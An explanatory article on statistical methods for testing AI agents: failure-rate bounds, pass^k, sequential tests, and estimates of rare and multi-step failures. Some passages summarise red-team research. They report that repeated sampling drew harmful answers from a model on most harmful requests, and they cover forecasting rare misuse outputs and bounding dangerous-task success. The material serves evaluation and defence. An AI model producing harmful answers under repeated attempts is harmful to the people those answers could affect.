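To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs 59 runs when the failure rate is 5% and 299 runs when it is 1%. At 30 seconds per run, testing a single case takes about half an hour at the 5% rate and two and a half hours at the 1% rate.

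### The rule of three

Usually the tester doesn't know the failure rate and wants to know how high it could be after a series of runs without a failure. The standard answer is the rate at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

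| Runs, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, because an agent that never fails would also produce a record with no failures. A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%.

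Passing every test is strong evidence that an agent has no common failures, but weak evidence about rare ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates this for 520 test prompts. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs would pass all 520 about 59% of the time, and one that fails once in 2,000 would pass them all about 77% of the time. A clean record therefore does little to distinguish the two agents.

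### Which failures the bound covers

The bound applies only to the distribution the cases came from. If a tester draws 300 requests at random from last month's customer messages and all of them pass, the 1% bound applies to messages like last month's. If 300 hand-picked edge cases pass, the tester has learned something about those cases but has no bound on how often customers will meet a failure, because the cases don't represent any such population.

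Testers also have to weight the failure rate on edge cases by how common such requests are. If requests above the refund limit make up 0.5% of messages, and the agent fails 20% of a random sample of them, they add 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

The calculation also assumes independent runs. If the tester runs 30 requests ten times each, and each request either always passes or always fails, the 300 runs contain only 30 independent results, and the bound rises from 1% to 9.5%. Bhardwaj lists other ways to lose independence, such as the provider reusing stored answers to identical inputs or updating the model during the test. Woo and colleagues used software that always produces the same output for the same input, so repeating a run would have added no information.

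The bound covers only failures that the oracle detects. If the oracle detects only half of all failures, 300 runs with no detected failures support an upper bound of about 2% on the actual failure rate.

### Many cases once or a few cases often

Suppose a tester can afford 1,000 runs, and a fault affects 1% of cases but shows in only 30% of runs on those cases. If the tester runs 1,000 different cases once each, every run has a 0.3% chance of exposing the fault:

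1 − 0.997^1000 ≈ 95%

If the tester instead runs 100 cases ten times each, ten runs on an affected case will expose the fault with probability 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. But the sample may not include an affected case at all:

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.97)^100 ≈ 62%

More repetition would hardly help, because 100 random cases have only a 63% chance of including an affected one.

Running more cases, instead of repeating fewer, also gives a better estimate of the average failure rate, which is 0.3% in this example. The standard error is 0.17 percentage points with 1,000 cases run once each. It rises to 0.33 points with 100 cases run ten times each, because the estimate then depends more on which cases were chosen.

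Both comparisons leave out the time needed to write a new case and its oracle. Writing them can take much longer than repeating an old case, which makes repetition more worthwhile.

### What repetition adds

Repeating a case shows how often it fails, which a single run can't. This matters most after a repair. If a case failed in 30% of runs before the repair and the repair had no effect, ten runs would all pass about 3% of the time. If it failed in 5% of runs, they would all pass about 60% of the time.

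Repetition also helps separate the effect of a change in the test from ordinary variation between runs. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) therefore ran coding agents repeatedly on original programs and on rewritten versions that behaved the same. Success rates fell by up to 6.7 percentage points on the rewritten versions, but the drop was statistically significant in only 6 of 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark.

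A tester learns more from repeated runs when more cases have uncertain outcomes. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so only 35 had mixed results. *ORAgentBench* (2026) found more variation when DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted 107 planning and optimisation tasks three times each. The agent solved 47 tasks at least once but only 14 every time, so 33 had mixed results after just three runs.

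A tester can save runs by repeating only the uncertain cases. *JustRUA* (2026), which tests GPT-6 agents that control robots, repeats 23 unreliable tasks and runs the other 19 once. These 111 runs give a steadier overall score than running all 42 tasks three times, which takes 126. However, the researchers needed results from earlier rounds to identify the unreliable tasks. A team without such results could run every case once, then repeat the failures and the cases where a mistake would be most serious.

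### Passing every time

Companies often need an agent that succeeds consistently, not just on average. The paper that introduced the customer-service benchmark *τ-bench* (2024) measures this with *pass^k*, the chance that *k* independent runs of the same task all succeed. For a task that succeeded in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate counts the groups of *k* runs that contain no failure:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

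Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. If the refund agent passes a case in 8 of 10 runs, pass^3 is 56 ÷ 120, or 47%. The better-known *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. For the same case, pass@3 is 100%, because any three runs include at least one success. That figure is useful to a programmer who can test three answers and keep the best, but it would be misleading for a tool that pays out money on every attempt.

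The benchmark then averages pass^k across tasks, so agents with the same success rate can get different scores. An agent that passes each case 80% of the time has a pass^8 of 17%, while one that always passes 80% of the cases and always fails the rest has a pass^8 of 80%. The second agent is easier to manage because the shop can identify the failing cases and send them to staff.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites the original result for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which succeeded in 61% of single runs on retail tasks and passed all eight runs on 25% of tasks. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, GPT-4o would have passed all eight runs on only 2% of tasks, so it must have been quite consistent on some tasks.

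Pass^k measures how often an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task, but a customer who asks for one refund cares about a single run. For that customer, a pass^8 of 17% makes the agent sound much less reliable than it is. Pass^k is also an average across tasks, so it can stay level while some tasks improve and others get worse. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) addresses this by comparing repeated runs task by task.

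### Pass, fail or inconclusive

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay calculates a 95% confidence interval for an agent's success rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. For example, if the required rate is 85%, 45 successes in 50 runs is inconclusive because the interval extends both below and above 85%.

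| Runs | Successes | Lower end of the interval | Verdict at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 79% | inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 83% | inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | just above 85% | pass |

Under this rule, ten successes in ten runs are also inconclusive, because the interval starts at 72%. The agent would need 22 successes in a row to pass at a threshold of 85%, and 381 at 99%. The inconclusive verdict keeps testers from treating too few runs as proof of success or failure.

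To compare two versions of an agent, a tester should give both the same cases and look at those where the results differ. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends this method, called McNemar's test, for robot trials. Suppose the old version passes 85 of 100 cases and the new one passes 76, with 12 cases passed only by the old version and 3 only by the new. If the two versions were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 3.5% of the time. If the tester treated the two sets of results as unrelated samples, the same difference would not be statistically significant.

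Small differences still take many runs to detect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that an improvement of one percentage point requires 36 runs per agent when scores vary by a typical amount, and 8 when they vary least.

A large suite also produces false alarms. If each of 70 comparisons has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a decline, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. AgentAssay corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence from each comparison as the number of comparisons grows.

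### Stopping early

A tester who checks an ordinary confidence interval after every run and stops as soon as it looks good will pass too many bad agents. A *sequential test* sets its stopping rules in advance to allow for these repeated checks. AgentAssay uses a method by the statistician Abraham Wald, which tracks how much more likely the results are under one success rate than under another.

Suppose the tester wants to distinguish a success rate of 90% from one of 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a decline. The tester keeps a score that starts at 1, multiplying it by 0.80 ÷ 0.90, or 0.89, after each success and by 0.20 ÷ 0.10, or 2, after each failure. The agent passes if the score falls to 0.105 and fails if it reaches 18. Twenty successes in a row at the start are enough for a pass, and five failures in a row are enough for a fail.

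If the true rate is exactly 90% or 80%, the sequential test takes about 54 runs on average. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates needs about 100. (Bhardwaj's worked example gives averages of 52 and 34, but the formulas in the paper give about 54 for both.) If the true rate is near 85%, the average rises to about 80 runs because the results fit both hypotheses about equally well.

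Bhardwaj reports a larger saving of 78%, from 100 runs to 22. But every run in that experiment succeeded, so each test stopped at the earliest possible point. The figure therefore applies to an agent that never fails, and the experiment does not show how well the test detects a decline in the success rate. *Physical AI* cites a sequential test for robots that reduced trials by up to 32% with no loss of accuracy.

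### Failure types that have not appeared yet

The methods so far count failures without asking whether they are new. Suppose 400 runs of the refund agent reveal several types of failure, 12 of which appeared exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate* gives the chance that the next run will show a type not seen before:

types seen exactly once ÷ runs = 12 ÷ 400 = 3%

If we removed one of the 400 runs at random, the chance that it was the only run to show its type of failure would be 12 in 400, or 3%. The next run is in much the same position because nobody has seen it yet, so its chance of showing a new type of failure is also about 3%. With only 12 such types, this estimate could easily be wrong by a percentage point in either direction.

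The estimate doesn't show how many unseen types remain. One type could account for the whole 3%, or hundreds of rare ones could together. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, so the next new type could be as minor as a clumsy sentence or as serious as a duplicate refund.

Böhme (2018) brought this method from ecology to fuzzing in *STADS*, treating each kind of program behaviour as a species. The method is useful even when a fuzzer has found no vulnerabilities, because a first vulnerability would be a new kind of behaviour. The chance of finding one on the next input therefore can't exceed the chance of finding any new behaviour.

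Böhme tested the estimates on six programs over a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing. The fuzzer kept choosing inputs based on what it had already found, which breaks the assumption that every input comes from the same distribution. The estimates still became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. This result may not carry over to 400 runs, because fuzzers can run far more tests than an agent tester can. Google's fuzzing service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day when Böhme wrote.

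The method also has limits in fuzzing. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the estimate as the risk that an attacker with a similar fuzzer and no more resources finds something the tester missed. An attacker with a better fuzzer could find more. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes checking the reliability of related estimates of the coverage a fuzzer can reach.

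For agents, the tester also has to decide what counts as a type of failure. If a model sorts the failures and gives the same failure two names, it creates types that seem to have appeared only once, which raises the estimate. Repeating the same cases lowers the estimate, because a failure that appears in all ten runs of one case counts as common even if only that case can trigger it. Running each randomly chosen case only once avoids this.

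### Estimating failures too rare to see

By the rule of three, showing that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 runs takes 300,000 runs without a failure. At 30 seconds per run, that is more than three months of continuous testing. Researchers have tried to estimate such rates from fewer runs, mostly for single answers from language models.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest requests in a sample. They measure the probability *p* that each request produces a harmful answer, convert the ten highest values into scores, −ln(−ln p), and plot each score against the logarithm of the number of requests it would take, on average, to see a score that high. If the points lie near a straight line, extending the line predicts how risky the riskiest request in a much larger set would be.

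The researchers used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. In their main misuse experiment, the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A tenfold underestimate would turn a true rate of one in 1,000 into a forecast of one in 10,000.

The forecast assumes that the line continues beyond the sample and that later requests come from the same distribution. The method would also be slow for an agent, because a tester would have to estimate the probabilities by repeating each request, whereas Jones and colleagues mostly read them directly from the model. Running 1,000 requests 100 times each would take about 35 days at 30 seconds per run.

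In *importance sampling*, the tester alters the model so that rare failures happen more often, then corrects for the change by weighting each failure. The weight is the failure's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model produces a certain failure 100 times as often, each occurrence counts as one hundredth of a failure.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used this to estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Such low rates matter when a request is repeated many times. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. Harmless changes of wording could shift the rate by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one sentence may be a poor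 guide to the rate for its paraphrases.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026) estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion by altering a model's weights. They used two small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, so that they could check the estimates against independently calculated probabilities. For the smaller model and the rarest events, 95% of estimates were within about a factor of 16 of the true probability.

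Importance sampling can fail without warning. An agent might issue a duplicate refund by retrying after a timeout or by writing two calls in one reply. If the altered model makes only the first more common, the sample may contain no example of the second, and the estimate will be too low. Importance sampling also requires access to the model's internals.

RareTrap, the method Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needs only the model's replies. It estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If 10% of prompts produce a long reply, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those exceed the chosen limit, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. At each stage, the method generates variations of the prompts that produced the longest replies. It estimated the probability of extremely long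 replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among other models, with as few as 200 evaluations.

This requires a failure that can be measured by degree. A reply can be close to too long, but a refund is either a duplicate or not, so the tester would need a substitute measure, such as the number of unsafe retries. RareTrap's prompts also come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues say the results can be used to compare models, but not to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

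### Failures that take several steps

Some serious failures happen only when several things go wrong in order. A tester can test each step separately by starting the agent there, but combining the results requires further assumptions. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) analyse this approach for evaluations of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task.

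Suppose the task has four steps, and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. The researchers ask how many more attempts the agent could make while its chance of completing the whole task stays below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 if every failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. A tester therefore needs to know what survives a failed attempt, such as a saved file or a login that still works.

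Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the test, whatever has happened earlier, and the tests don't check this. Multiplying the rates for separate steps can also give a badly wrong result when their failures share a cause. If two checks each fail 1% of the time, multiplication suggests that both fail in one run out of 10,000, but if the same outdated order record causes both failures, they happen together in one run out of 100.
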